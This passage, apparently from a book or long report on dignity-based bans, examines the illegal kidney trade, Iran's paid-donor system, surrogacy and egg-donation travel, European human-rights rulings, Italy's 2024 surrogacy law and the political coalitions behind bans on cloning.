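In 2001 Madhav Goyal and colleagues interviewed 305 people in Chennai who had sold a kidney, on average six years earlier. Nearly all had sold to pay off debts. Brokers and clinics had promised them an average of $1,410 and paid $1,070. Few had since escaped poverty. Their family incomes had fallen by about a third, most were still in debt, and 86 percent said their health had worsened. The study had no comparison group, so other misfortunes may explain part of the decline. Supporters of legal payment point out that people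 who sell illegally cannot sue a broker who cheats them.

Doctors' organisations tried to make the rule international. In 2008 the Transplantation Society and the International Society of Nephrology brought together more than 150 doctors, officials and scholars, who agreed on the Declaration of Istanbul. It condemns organ trafficking and transplant tourism as violations of equity, justice and human dignity. The declaration is not legally binding, but medical journals and professional societies can refuse to deal with surgeons who ignore it.

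The Council of Europe went further with a treaty against trafficking in human organs, which opened for signature in 2015 and came into force in 2018. Countries that join must make it a crime to remove an organ from a living person who has not freely consented, or who has received or been offered money for it. They must also punish those who knowingly transplant such an organ, or who recruit donors or recipients for profit. Each country may decide whether to prosecute the seller.

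### From seller to patient

An illegal transplant needs far more people than a drug deal. A broker finds a patient with money, and a recruiter finds someone poor enough to sell. A laboratory must test whether the two match. The broker then either forges evidence that they are related, so that an honest hospital will operate, or sends both to a clinic that does not check. Surgeons, an anaesthetist and nurses perform the operations, and the patient needs drugs afterwards to stop the body from rejecting the kidney.

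The best-known case began in November 2008, when police at Pristina airport in Kosovo noticed a young Turkish man who looked ill. He had just had a kidney removed at Medicus, a private clinic in the city, where police found the elderly Israeli who had received it. Recruiters had brought in sellers from Turkey, Russia, Moldova and Kazakhstan, some of whom were never paid. In 2013 a court in Pristina convicted the clinic's owner, the urologist Lutfi Dervishi, along with his son and an anaesthetist.

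Another prosecution did not reach a verdict until 18 November 2026, when a Moscow court sentenced Boris Wolfman, an Israeli citizen, to 12 years in a high-security prison colony for his part in the Kosovo transplants, according to Коммерсантъ's *Суд в Москве приговорил к 12 годам врача из Израиля* (2026). Russian investigators said that three Russians had lost kidneys to German and Israeli patients. Медведева (2026), in *Обещали €8 тысяч за почку*, reports that the group promised sellers €8,000 each, while Son Dakika's *Bu işin 'kralı' olarak anılıyordu!* (2026) puts the price to patients at €80,000 or more. The brokers had to cover surgery and travel out of the difference. Wolfman denied guilt, and his lawyers described the business as medical tourism. He had left Israel in 2015, and Turkey deported him in 2025.

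American hospitals screen living donors, but brokers can deceive the hospitals. In 2011 Levy Izhak Rosenbaum of Brooklyn became the first person convicted under the National Organ Transplant Act of 1984. He had charged three New Jersey patients at least $120,000 each and coached the sellers to invent a personal connection with the recipients.

### Counting illegal transplants

Nobody knows how many people buy organs. In 2007 the researcher Yosuke Shimazono collected figures from health officials, doctors and journalists for an article in the WHO's *Bulletin*. He estimated that about 5 percent of all transplant recipients in 2005 had bought an organ abroad. Experts at a WHO meeting in 2007 suggested that trafficking accounted for 5 to 10 percent of kidney transplants.

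Many later figures are based on that range. In 2017 Global Financial Integrity, a Washington think tank, estimated that there were about 12,000 illegal transplants a year, worth between $840 million and $1.7 billion. It took 10 percent of the transplants recorded worldwide and multiplied that number by reported prices. This method applied a guess about kidneys to hearts and lungs, which a living person cannot sell in the same way. It also implies that illegal transplants increase whenever hospitals perform more legal ones.

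Police records give much lower numbers. Organ removal accounts for well under 1 percent of the trafficking victims that governments report to the UN. But sellers who agreed to the operation rarely complain, and patients have strong reasons to keep quiet. The evidence makes thousands of illegal transplants a year plausible, but it can't confirm that number or show whether the trade has grown or shrunk worldwide.

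### What reduced the trade

Figures for individual countries are better. Israeli insurers used to reimburse patients for transplants abroad, even if the patient had bought the organ. A 2008 law banned the organ trade and stopped insurers from paying for foreign transplants that involved it. Benita Padilla and colleagues reported in 2013 that the number of Israelis who received kidneys abroad fell from 155 in 2006 to 35 in 2011.

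The Philippines had been one of the main destinations for foreign patients. In 2008 its government banned foreigners from receiving kidneys from living Filipinos who were not related to them. The number of foreign recipients fell from 531 in 2007 to two in 2011, according to the same study.

The two declines are not independent evidence, since some Israelis had been buying kidneys in the Philippines. China also restricted transplants for foreigners in 2007, and Israel's new law encouraged legal donation by compensating living donors for lost earnings and giving registered donors priority if they ever needed an organ. Donations rose, so fewer patients had a reason to travel. Some Israelis may have bought kidneys secretly, but they would have needed follow-up care at home, so large numbers would have been hard to hide.

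Even with these doubts, the falls are too large to dismiss. Neither government had to catch every broker, because both acted on organisations that kept records and had much to lose. An insurer will obey a clear rule about reimbursement, and a hospital can check a patient's passport.

Long prison sentences have achieved less where officials supervise hospitals poorly. Pakistan's 2010 ban carries up to ten years in prison, but IANS's *Pakistan's illegal kidney trade thrives despite transplant law* (2026) describes networks that still exploit gaps in the oversight of laboratories and medical supplies. Mughal's *Organ trade network busted* (2026) reports that Pakistani investigators arrested five suspects and froze property worth 87.5 million rupees in October 2026. IANS's *Bangladeshi national involved in kidney smuggling racket arrested in Bengal* (2026) reports that Kolkata police arrested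 a man in August 2026 on suspicion of running a cross-border kidney racket. Delhi police had arrested him over the same trade in 2024.

### Iran's paid donors

Iran is the only country that openly allows people to sell a kidney. Since 1988, a patient with no relative who is a suitable donor has been able to go to a patients' association, which finds a seller without charging a fee. The state pays for the surgery and gives the seller a fixed sum and a year's health insurance. The recipient also pays the seller an amount they negotiate, and charities help patients who cannot afford it. Foreigners may not buy kidneys from Iranians.

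The nephrologist Ahad Ghods reported that this system had eliminated the waiting list for kidneys by 1999. Critics answered that many Iranians, especially in rural areas, never joined the list because no doctor had diagnosed and referred them. Poor access to care therefore partly explained the short list. Still, payment clearly increased the supply of kidneys, while no rich country had enough for everyone on its waiting list.

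Ghods and colleagues studied 500 transplants in Iran and classed 84 percent of the sellers and half of the recipients as poor. So the system does not simply move kidneys from poor to rich, although very few sellers were well off. Ghods also argued, in work that Roth cites, that paying donors relieves patients' relatives of family pressure to give a kidney. Opponents of payment seldom mention this kind of coercion, which a ban on sales may make worse.

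Sellers' accounts are less encouraging. The urologist Javaad Zargooshi interviewed 300 of them in the city of Kermanshah, some of them years after the operation, and 85 percent said they would definitely not do it again. Surveys done sooner after the operation have found much more satisfaction, perhaps because the sellers still had some of the money. Legal payment had not solved the problem Goyal found in Chennai, where people sold a kidney to get out of debt and often fell back into it. A richer country with better aftercare might get better results, but none has tried legal payment.

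### Roth's account of repugnance

The Nobel-winning economist Alvin Roth calls a transaction repugnant if some people want to take part in it and others think nobody should be allowed to. He argues that such disapproval can limit a market as firmly as technology or cost does. He thinks economists are wrong to assume, as they tend to, that people will drop their objections once they see how much everyone gains.

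People who admire a gift may condemn the sale of the same thing. Roth traces this reaction to several fears: that a price turns a person into an object, that a large payment leaves the poor unable to refuse, and that allowing one kind of sale will lead to something worse, such as lenders demanding a kidney as collateral. Repugnance can fade or grow. Many Christians once condemned lending at interest, while colonial Americans accepted contracts of servitude that almost everyone now finds abhorrent.

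Roth helped design kidney exchanges, which avoid the objection to payment. If a woman wants to give her husband a kidney but has the wrong blood type, and another couple has the opposite problem, each donor can give to the other's partner. Lawyers worried that a kidney received in return might count as valuable consideration. Congress exempted such exchanges in 2007, as the Congressional Research Service's *Living Organ Donation and Valuable Consideration* explains. Hardly anyone found them offensive, which suggests that people object more to money than to getting something in return.

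This explains why bans last but does not justify them. The philosopher Janet Radcliffe-Richards and colleagues argued in 1998 that the disgust of the rich and healthy cannot justify taking away "the only hope of the destitute and dying". Roth asks anyone who agrees to consider a willing adult who offers to sell an eye or an arm. The usual arguments for kidney sales apply there too, though a supporter could say that losing an eye does far more damage than losing a kidney. If someone still objects when the seller gets a fair price and good care, the objection is probably about dignity.

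### The kidney payment experiment

In *Paying for Kidneys?*, Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2019) measured how many Americans hold that kind of objection. In late 2017 they surveyed 2,666 adults who matched the US population by sex, age, race and education. Each person read about the kidney shortage, then compared the current system with one of eight alternatives. These differed in whether the donor received $30,000 or $100,000, whether it came as cash or something like a tuition voucher, and whether a public agency or the patient paid.

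Each person then chose between the two systems five times. The researchers asked them to assume that paying donors would produce a given number of transplants a year, which ranged from 19,000, about the number at the time, to 38,000, enough to meet the annual need. Someone who cares mainly about saving lives should become more willing to accept payment as the number rises, while someone who thinks sales are wrong in themselves should not.

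About 57 percent supported payment even if it produced no extra transplants, and about 70 percent supported it if it produced enough to meet the whole need. The size and form of the payment made little difference, but who paid mattered a great deal. As transplants increased, support rose from 64 to 77 percent if a public agency paid and from 49 to 63 percent if the patient paid. People mainly feared that patients who could not pay would lose their chance of a kidney.

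About 21 percent of respondents opposed payment however many transplants it would produce, 46 percent always supported it, and 18 percent switched from opposition to support when the gain was large enough. The 21 percent most closely match supporters of a dignity-based ban, although some may have opposed payment because of fixed views about fairness instead.

To test whether people would act on their survey answers, the researchers offered them an extra dollar for themselves if they authorised a one-dollar donation to a foundation that favours more compensation for donors. Only 21.4 percent of the firm opponents agreed, compared with 42.9 percent of everyone else. A dollar is a small sacrifice, but the result suggests that the opponents meant what they said.

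The experiment undermines the idea that the American ban survives because most people find all payment abhorrent, although it did not ask people to vote on an actual law, with campaigns on both sides.

### Payment at the edges

The 1984 Act lists bone marrow as an organ. At the time, doctors collected it by pushing long needles into the donor's hip bone under anaesthetic. Marrow produces blood stem cells, which patients with leukaemia may need after treatment has destroyed their own. Finding a matching donor is very difficult, particularly for people of mixed ancestry. The charity MoreMarrowDonors.org wanted to offer donors $3,000 as a scholarship, a housing allowance or a gift to a charity of their choice. It challenged the ban together with patients' families and a transplant doctor.

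By then most donors gave stem cells by apheresis. For five days, the donor takes a drug that moves more stem cells from the marrow into the bloodstream. A machine then filters them out of blood drawn from a vein. The government argued that the cells were still part of the marrow. In *Flynn v. Holder* (2012), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit replied that red blood cells also come from the marrow, yet the government accepted that people may sell blood. The court ruled that stem cells taken from a vein are part of the blood, so donors may accept payment for them.

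The court upheld the ban on paying for marrow from the hip bone. It thought Congress could reasonably fear that the poor would sell organs at great risk to themselves, or that a matching donor would demand all of a dying patient's money. It also accepted that Congress could act on a widespread revulsion at selling human flesh, and quoted Leon Kass, who had called transplantation itself "a noble form of cannibalism".

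The Los Angeles Times' *Court rejects Obama plea to reconsider bone marrow ruling* (2012) reports that none of the court's 25 active judges wanted to rehear the case. In 2013 the health department proposed to classify these stem cells as part of an organ, which would have restored the ban, but it withdrew the proposal in 2017. That left a new technique outside the law's wording.

Some legislators want to go further. The *End Kidney Deaths Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would give people who donate a kidney to a stranger a tax credit of $10,000 a year for five years. The credit is refundable, so donors who owe no tax would also receive the money. The government, not the patient, would pay, which is the arrangement Elias and colleagues found most acceptable.

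According to *Malliotakis Reintroduces Bipartisan End Kidney Deaths Act* (2025), from the office of Rep. Nicole Malliotakis, the bill could save up to 100,000 people. Only 447 Americans gave a kidney to a stranger in 2023, so saving that many people over the proposed programme's ten years would require roughly a twentyfold increase in such donations, or somewhat less if many donors started chains of exchanges. By September 2026 the bill had not moved beyond its introduction, according to *End Kidney Deaths Act* on the bill tracker PolicyRisk. An earlier proposal would have authorised government-run trials of incentives. A Cato Institute article supported it because evidence would make the debate less polarised.

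Congress finds it much easier to remove the costs of donating than to pay donors. In early December 2026 the Senate unanimously passed a bill to protect living donors' insurance and medical leave, according to the PKD Foundation (2026), a charity for people with inherited kidney disease. The bill keeps the distinction between compensating a donor for a loss and paying for a kidney, while a $50,000 credit would be hard to describe as compensation.

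### Whether the ban has held

Almost every government still forbids organ sales, and the main medical organisations condemn them. There is good evidence that people buy kidneys in several countries despite the bans. But even by the highest common estimate of illegal transplants, about nine in ten kidney transplants are legal. The bans may still be worth having, just as a law against theft can be worth having even though some people steal.

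Bans on organ sales work better in some countries than in others. In the United States, a seller needs a hospital's cooperation, and hospitals have strong reasons to obey the law. In Pakistan or India, brokers can find clinics that will break it. Nobody has shown that people in those countries care less about dignity, so weaker supervision and greater poverty probably explain the difference.

The ban's legitimacy is also less secure than its legal status suggests. Governments and doctors support it firmly, but the American survey found a majority willing to pay donors. Patients also die who might have lived if someone had been allowed to sell them a kidney, a harm that bans on cloning have never caused. Israel reduced this harm by increasing legal donation while cutting off money for illegal transplants. Where the supply at home stays short, a strict ban may protect a country's own poor but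 send its richer patients abroad to buy organs from even poorer people.

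## Surrogacy and egg donation bans, and travel abroad

Buying a kidney is illegal almost everywhere, but people who want a surrogate or a donated egg can usually travel to a country where the treatment is lawful and come home with a child or a pregnancy. By then the authorities at home can't prevent it. They can punish them or refuse to recognise them as the legal parents, but either response also affects a child who did nothing wrong.

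In surrogacy, a woman agrees to carry a pregnancy for other people, the intended parents, and to give them the baby at birth. Clinics now usually use an egg from the intended mother or a donor, so the surrogate has no genetic link to the child. Commercial surrogates earn a fee, while altruistic ones receive only their expenses. Many opponents object mainly to the fee, which they think turns the child into merchandise. Others reject unpaid surrogacy too. In testimony to the Italian Senate, *Surrogazione di maternità come "reato universale"*, Luccioli (2024) argues that every form of surrogacy offends the dignity of both mother and child. That objection doesn't depend on how surrogacy affects surrogates' health, so it can support a dignity-based ban.

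Egg donation is easier to hide than surrogacy. A German woman can travel to Prague to become pregnant with a donor's egg, then give birth in her local hospital. German law treats the woman who gives birth as the mother, so she never has to tell an official where the egg came from. Parents who use a foreign surrogate, however, need a passport for the baby and, eventually, recognition of a foreign birth certificate.

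### How many people travel

The best-known study of reproductive travel, led by the London fertility specialist Françoise Shenfield, appeared in 2010. Forty-six clinics in Belgium, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Slovenia, Spain and Switzerland returned 1,230 questionnaires completed by foreign patients over one month. Almost a third of the patients came from Italy, and the next largest groups came from Germany, the Netherlands and France. About 71 percent of the Italians and 80 percent of the Germans said they had travelled for legal reasons, compared with very few of the British, whose law was more permissive.

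Shenfield's team scaled these results up to a full year and allowed for clinics that had not taken part. It estimated that 11,000 to 14,000 patients a year crossed a European border for 24,000 to 30,000 cycles of treatment. The estimate is rough because the clinics had volunteered and the team had to guess their share of the market. The study did not include surrogacy, so the estimate is little guide to how many people travel for it.

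European fertility registries now routinely collect some data on patients who travel abroad for treatment. *ART in Europe, 2017* recorded 16,733 cross-border cycles in eight countries. *ART in Europe, 2019* recorded 33,003 in 13 countries, more than half of them with donated eggs. The later total includes the Czech Republic and Greece, two popular destinations missing from the earlier one, so travel did not necessarily double in two years.

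In the 2019 data, only 13.8 percent of patients gave a ban at home as their main reason for travelling. If that share applied to every cycle, bans would account for about 4,500 cycles. Patients more often wanted cheaper treatment (43 percent) or better treatment (30 percent). These reasons overlap, however. For example, a country that permits egg donation but forbids paying donors may have so few donors that patients go abroad to avoid a long wait.

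Legalising a treatment doesn't end travel for it either. *The market for reproductive tourism* reports a survey of 128 foreign patients in Greece, three years after Italy's ban on donor eggs ended. Italians were the largest national group, and egg donation was the most common treatment. France opened assisted reproduction to single women in 2021, but some of those interviewed in 2022 and 2023 for *From reproductive violence to empowerment* were still having treatment in Spain.

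Nobody has comparable figures for surrogacy. UNIGE's *Law and Policymaking Guidelines* (2026), from a research project at Italian universities, points out that court records show only the families that had trouble with their papers, since registering a child without difficulty produces no judgment.

### Surrogacy moves from country to country

India was the main low-cost destination in the 2000s. It had English-speaking doctors, private clinics and no statute on surrogacy. In 2012 the government restricted surrogacy visas to married opposite-sex couples, and many gay couples and single people went to Thailand instead. India barred all foreigners from hiring surrogates in 2015, and a 2021 law banned commercial surrogacy altogether.

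Thailand outlawed commercial surrogacy and barred foreigners from using surrogates there after two scandals in August 2014. An Australian couple had taken home a healthy girl while her twin brother Gammy, who had Down's syndrome, stayed with his Thai surrogate. Police also found that a wealthy Japanese man had fathered more than a dozen babies through surrogates. After the ban, an Australian court found that the couple had not abandoned Gammy.

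Some clinics had already moved to Nepal, which let foreigners use surrogates as long as the women were not Nepali, so brokers brought in Indian women. After the April 2015 earthquake, Israel flew about two dozen newborns out of the country, and the publicity made many Nepalis aware of the business for the first time. The Supreme Court suspended it in August, and the government ended it in September.

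Brokers then turned to Cambodia, where the health ministry banned surrogacy in late 2016. In 2018 police arrested 32 pregnant surrogates and charged them with human trafficking. The court released them on condition that they raise the children, who were not genetically theirs. The trade continued despite the ban, and in December 2024 a court convicted thirteen women from the Philippines in a similar case. The king pardoned them, and they went home.

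These closures reduced the open trade in each country, but a surrogacy business is easy to move. Embryos can travel frozen, doctors can work in rented clinics, and surrogates can cross borders as easily as customers do. When a government closed its market, brokers could reopen in a neighboring country within months, often one with less experience supervising them.

Ukraine became Europe's leading cheap destination for surrogacy. In spring 2020, when the pandemic closed its borders, dozens of newborns waited in a Kyiv hotel for parents who could not reach them. The business survived the Russian invasion. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Maternita' surrogata, da Lituania a Polonia, come si comportano i Paesi Ue* reports an estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 surrogate births a year in Ukraine, about 90 percent of them for foreign couples. A surrogate receives a monthly allowance and, after the birth, $15,000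 to $20,000, which is three to four times an average yearly income.

Surrogacy in the United States costs $100,000 to $200,000, according to the same report, compared with $45,000 to $80,000 in Georgia or Armenia. Georgia's government announced in 2023 that it would exclude foreigners, but Radiocor still listed the country as a destination in November 2026. Other intended parents go to Mexico, Colombia or northern Cyprus.

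Greece permits only altruistic surrogacy, but has accepted foreign couples. Grotti (2026), in *Inizia in Grecia il maxiprocesso all'utero in affitto*, reports that the managers of the country's best-known surrogacy clinic went on trial in October 2026 for human trafficking "on an industrial scale". The charges are unproven. If they are true, the rule against payment did not protect the women, because compliance was hard to supervise.

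### The child's rights

When parents bring a surrogate-born child home, officials must decide who the child's legal parents are. Refusing to recognise the parents would discourage other couples from travelling, but it could leave the child without a settled nationality, inheritance or legal tie to the people raising it. The European Court of Human Rights has dealt with this conflict mainly under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life.

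The leading case, the European Court of Human Rights' *Mennesson v. France* (2014), involved Dominique and Sylvie Mennesson, a French couple who could not conceive because Sylvie was infertile. They went to California, where a surrogate carried embryos made with Dominique's sperm and a donor's eggs. She gave birth to twins in October 2000, and a Californian judgment named the Mennessons as their parents. The French consulate suspected surrogacy and alerted prosecutors. An investigating judge dropped the criminal case in 2004 because the acts had been lawful where they took place.

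The civil case lasted much longer. French law makes surrogacy agreements void, so the courts refused to give effect to the American birth certificates. They reasoned that the twins could still live with the Mennessons and were still their children under Californian law.

The Strasbourg judges accepted that France could try to deter its citizens from using surrogates abroad. They gave governments wide discretion over surrogacy itself, because European countries disagree about it, but much less over a child's parentage, because it is part of the child's identity. They found no violation of the family's right to live together, since the family was already doing so. But they ruled that France had violated the twins' right to private life, partly because French law prevented the twins from establishing a legal tie even to their biological father.

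The judges limited what France could do to families who had used surrogacy, but did not require it to permit the practice. France then changed its case law in 2015 to recognise biological fathers, according to the Council of Europe's *Mennesson v. France*.

The legal status of Sylvie Mennesson, who had no genetic link to the twins, was still unresolved. France's highest civil court asked the European Court of Human Rights for an advisory opinion. In April 2019, the European judges said that a state must offer some way to recognise an intended mother named on the foreign birth certificate. The state need not register the certificate, and adoption is enough if it is quick and effective. That October, the French court recognised Mennesson as the twins' mother without making her adopt them, because the dispute had already lasted almost nineteen years.

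Other rulings show how far the protection extends:

| Case | What the state did | Ruling on Article 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Paradiso and Campanelli v. Italy, 2017 | Removed a baby who had no genetic link to either parent | No violation |
| D v. France, 2020 | Made a genetic mother adopt her child | No violation |
| Valdís Fjölnisdóttir v. Iceland, 2021 | Refused to register two women with no genetic link, but let the child live with them | No violation |
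| D.B. v. Switzerland, 2022 | Gave a genetic father's partner no route to parenthood for nearly eight years | Violation of the child's rights |
| K.K. v. Denmark, 2022 | Refused an adoption because the intended mother had paid the surrogate | Violation of the children's rights |
| C v. Italy, 2023 | Left a child for four years without legal recognition of her genetic father | Violation of the child's rights |

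Paradiso and Campanelli were an Italian couple who had paid a Russian company for a child they believed was genetically the husband's. A DNA test showed that the baby was related to neither of them. The Italian authorities took him away at about nine months old and later placed him for adoption. A chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled for the couple in 2015, but the Grand Chamber reversed that decision two years later by eleven votes to six. Its reasons included the lack of a biological tie and the short time the three had spent together, according to the court's *Gestational surrogacy* (2023).

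So a state can still enforce its ban severely when neither intended parent is genetically related to the child. That affects few travellers, since most couples use the intended father's sperm. The Grand Chamber also relied on the Italian courts' finding that separation would not cause the baby grave or irreparable harm. That would be much harder to argue about a child who had lived with the couple for five years, so parents have a reason to avoid attention while the child is young.

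The Danish case dealt most directly with the moral reason for a ban. Denmark did not allow adoption when someone had paid for the necessary consent, a rule meant to stop people from buying children. By four votes to three, the judges held that Denmark could not apply it to twins whose intended mother was already raising them. The three dissenters thought the state could reasonably put more weight on preventing a trade in children. The Swiss case shows that these rulings apply even when a ban is in the constitution.

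The rulings have made travel less risky. In a French case of 2019, the Strasbourg court noted that full adoption by an intended mother took 4.1 months on average. Another four months is unlikely to deter a couple willing to spend tens of thousands of euros and wait nine months for a birth. *Procreative Rights in International Law* (2024) observes that the court protects the child's tie to a genetic father's spouse equally in same-sex and opposite-sex couples, but criticises it for treating intended mothers less favourably than genetic fathers.

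### Italy

Italy's Law 40 of 2004 was among the strictest fertility laws in Europe. It banned donor eggs and sperm, restricted treatment to opposite-sex couples, and let doctors create no more than three embryos at a time. It also made carrying out, organising or advertising surrogacy a crime, punishable by three months to two years in prison and a fine of €600,000 to €1 million. Opponents forced a referendum on parts of the law in 2005, but it failed because only about a quarter of voters took part.

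#### The end of the donor ban

Italy's Constitutional Court removed the three-embryo limit in 2009 and struck down the ban on donor eggs and sperm in 2014. It held that the choice to have children is part of a couple's freedom to direct their own lives. The judges objected that a law meant to help infertile people excluded those with the most serious infertility. They also objected that the ban made a fundamental right depend on wealth, because only couples with money could go abroad for treatment.

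Travel had therefore helped to defeat the ban in court. A ban that nobody could avoid by going abroad might have been harsh, but it would have treated rich and poor alike. Wealthy people can evade most laws by travelling, though, and few people would call those laws unconstitutional for that reason alone. The argument about inequality persuaded the judges because they had already decided that the couples had a right to the treatment.

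Italy still forbids payment for eggs, and few Italian women donate without it, so clinics import nearly all their donor eggs, mostly from Spain, where donors receive compensation. Italian patients no longer have to travel abroad for treatment, but the women who supply the eggs are still paid.

Other exclusions in the 2004 law remain. Sky TG24's *Fecondazione assistita, 'Pma per tutte'* (2026) reports on single women and female couples who still have to go abroad for treatment. In 2025 the Constitutional Court left the exclusion of single women in place but said parliament could change it. *Procreazione assistita, 50mila firme per aprire alle donne single* (Cavalli, 2026) reports that campaigners have since collected 50,000 signatures for a bill to change it.

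#### The surrogacy law of 2024

The Constitutional Court said in 2014 that its ruling on donors did not affect the surrogacy ban, and wrote in 2017 that surrogacy intolerably offends the dignity of women. A submission to the Camera dei deputati (2023), the lower house of parliament, explains that people may donate eggs and sperm if they make no profit, but surrogacy is a crime even when the surrogate acts out of friendship.

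Before 2024, that crime did not cover couples who went abroad. The lawyer Filomena Gallo, who opposed the new law, told a Senate committee that a 2011 circular required Italian consulates to report suspected cases to prosecutors (Gallo, 2024). But prosecutors had little to charge the couples with. In one case, a couple's twins were born in Ukraine, and a DNA test confirmed that the man was their father. The couple were accused only of lying about who the mother was (VareseNews, 2013).

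Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni's party, the Brothers of Italy, wanted to close this gap. The bill's promoters called surrogacy an "execrable example" of trade in women's bodies and in children. Families minister Eugenia Roccella said that "people are not objects, children cannot be bought", according to Fortune's *Italy outlaws surrogacy for citizens abroad* (2024). The Associazione Luca Coscioni, which opposes the law, acknowledges in *Universal Crime of Surrogacy* (2024) that supporters in parliament justified it on the grounds that surrogacy damages dignity.

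The Italian Senate gave final approval on 16 October 2024 to a law that makes Italian citizens punishable under Italian law for committing the 2004 surrogacy offence abroad. The law's only article adds one sentence to that offence, according to Università Cattolica's *Surrogacy as a universal crime*. The law took effect on 3 December 2024.

This offence covers only surrogacy by Italian citizens, although supporters called it a "universal crime". *GPA reato universale*, a briefing by the opposition Democratic Party's deputies (Deputati PD), explains that legislators amended the bill to limit it first to citizens and later to surrogacy. An Italian who buys eggs abroad commits no crime under it, and neither does a foreigner living in Rome who hires a surrogate in California.

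#### Few signs of prosecution

No conviction under the new law appears to have been reported by early December 2026. Two years is a short time for an Italian criminal case, and a couple whose surrogate was already pregnant in December 2024 could argue that the law did not apply to them. UNIGE's guidelines, published in February 2026, still recommended watching the courts to see what effect the law would have.

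The case that attracted most attention was Argentine. ANSA's *Italians held in Argentina over baby born via surrogacy* (2024) reports that police at Buenos Aires airport stopped two Italian men with a newborn girl whom an Argentine woman had carried. The Argentine authorities made the arrests nine days after the Italian Senate vote, but more than a month before the Italian law took effect.

Italian prosecutors face practical obstacles because the contract, the clinic and the surrogate are all in a foreign country that regards the arrangement as lawful and has little reason to help. Two men who return with a baby inevitably arouse suspicion, but a man and a woman may not if the foreign birth certificate names them both. By a common estimate, about 250 Italian couples a year used surrogates abroad before the law, and most were heterosexual. The law could therefore fall hardest on male couples,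 who are a minority of the people it covers.

BioNews' *Italy faces backlash over surrogacy and LGBTQ families* quotes the anthropologist Corinna Guerzoni, who thinks the law attacks how openly same-sex parents have lived. Fear may lead them to hide how their children were born. GLOBALCIT's *Italy’s new surrogacy law could leave children at the risk of statelessness* warns that a child may have no nationality if the country of birth does not grant citizenship and the parents are afraid to approach an Italian consulate.

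Judges also continue to separate the child's position from the parents' conduct. NT+ Diritto's *Non può essere negato il differimento di pena alla madre* reports a recent ruling about a woman who asked to postpone her prison sentence because she was caring for a child. The court held that suspicion of illegal surrogacy was not enough to refuse, because a foreign birth certificate named her as the mother and she lived with the child. In Bonzano v. Italy, the European Court of Human Rights accepted Italy's refusal to register both men in a couple as fathers, because the man with no genetic link to the child could adopt. Italy may therefore prosecute a man for obtaining a child through surrogacy, and its courts may then allow him to adopt that child.

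### When travel defeats a ban

Three conditions make these bans easy to evade. Buyers have the money and freedom to travel, at least one other country welcomes them, and they come home with a child or a pregnancy, which their own state cannot take away or ignore. Removing any one of these conditions would make evasion much harder. Most governments can do little about the first two. Italy can now prosecute a citizen who uses a surrogate abroad, but it cannot close a clinic in Kyiv. The recent campaign for a worldwide ban on surrogacy is an attempt to solve that problem.

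Surrogacy differs from many other banned trades because of the third condition. Customs officers can seize ivory or drugs without injuring anyone, but a state that takes away a surrogate-born child, or leaves it without parents, harms the person whose dignity the ban is supposed to protect. A government that treats all children as equal in dignity, however they were conceived, therefore has to accept the result of a surrogacy even though it condemns the practice.

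If a clinic abroad offered safe reproductive cloning, a cloned child brought to France would have the same claim to legal parents and papers as the Mennesson twins. French law already makes it a crime for citizens to clone abroad, but France has never had to enforce that law against the parent of a cloned child.

Court cases and interviews with practitioners cannot show how many couples considered surrogacy and gave up, so UNIGE's conclusion that Italy's ban has not deterred people who want to become parents is too strong. Surrogacy in Georgia or Armenia costs more than many Italian households earn in a year. Very few surrogates carry pregnancies in Italy, and clinics there cannot advertise for them.

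Egg donation provides some evidence that Italy's old ban reduced treatment as well as moving it to other countries. After 2014, donor treatment in Italian clinics grew from nothing to around ten thousand cycles a year, while some Italians continued to go abroad. Demand also rose because people were having children later, but many of the patients treated in Italy would probably have gone without treatment if they had still needed to travel.

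Whether making surrogacy rare at home counts as success depends on the ban's purpose. Italy's ban has largely worked if it is meant to keep Italian women from becoming surrogates. But if surrogacy violates the dignity of any woman who does it, moving the pregnancy from Milan to Kyiv achieves nothing, and the woman who carries it is likely to be poorer. Italian legislators took the second view in 2024 when they extended the crime to surrogacy abroad, but the extended law is difficult to enforce without hurting children.

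## Political coalitions behind the bans

The right-wing parties that passed Italy's surrogacy law disagree with most feminists about abortion, but some feminists who defend abortion rights also want to abolish surrogacy. Campaigns against cloning and against paying women for eggs have attracted similar alliances between groups that support the same ban for different reasons.

In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) used the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for cases where people settle on a particular outcome, and perhaps a modest reason for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. For example, three people may support a law to protect endangered species without having to persuade one another of their reasons. One may think humans have duties to nature, another that ecosystems depend on rare species, and the third that an obscure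 plant might yield a medicine. A more recent example is the 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, which both Steve Bannon and Prince Harry signed.

Sunstein also described the opposite case, in which people share an abstract principle but disagree about what it requires. For example, people who agree that murder is wrong can still disagree about abortion. The UN's 2005 declaration on cloning was an agreement of this kind, since governments endorsed human dignity but disagreed about whether research cloning violates it.

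Sunstein was thinking mainly of judges, who have to decide the case before them even if they don't share a theory. Legislators have no such duty, so if they cannot agree on the details of a ban, they can pass nothing, as the US Congress did with cloning.

### Two camps against cloning

Religious conservatives wanted to outlaw all human cloning, mainly because research cloning destroys embryos. Leon Kass supported the same ban, but he was more concerned about the manufacture of children. He and Daniel Callahan wrote in a joint article that the decision on cloning was far more momentous than the one on stem cell funding, which was getting most of the attention (Kass and Callahan 2001). Callahan had helped found the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, and later signed a letter to the Senate from left-wing opponents of cloning.

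Conservatives also disagreed about embryos. The columnist Charles Krauthammer, a member of Kass's council, opposed research cloning without believing that an embryo is a person. The Nation's hostile article *Attack of the Anti-Cloners* conceded that people who regard embryos as persons have a clear moral position, but denied that Kass and Krauthammer had one.

Critics on the left were more worried about companies and women's health. In January 2002, 67 prominent progressives signed a statement in favour of outlawing the cloning of embryos. Jeremy Rifkin, a long-standing critic of the biotechnology industry, explained their reasons in *Fusion Biopolitics*, an article in The Nation. He feared that a market in eggs would tempt women into dangerous treatment, and that companies holding patents on embryos would gain control over human reproduction. But he also called cloning "an act of production,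 not creation", which is very close to Kass's contrast between making and begetting, though Rifkin thought of the maker as a corporation where Kass saw the parent.

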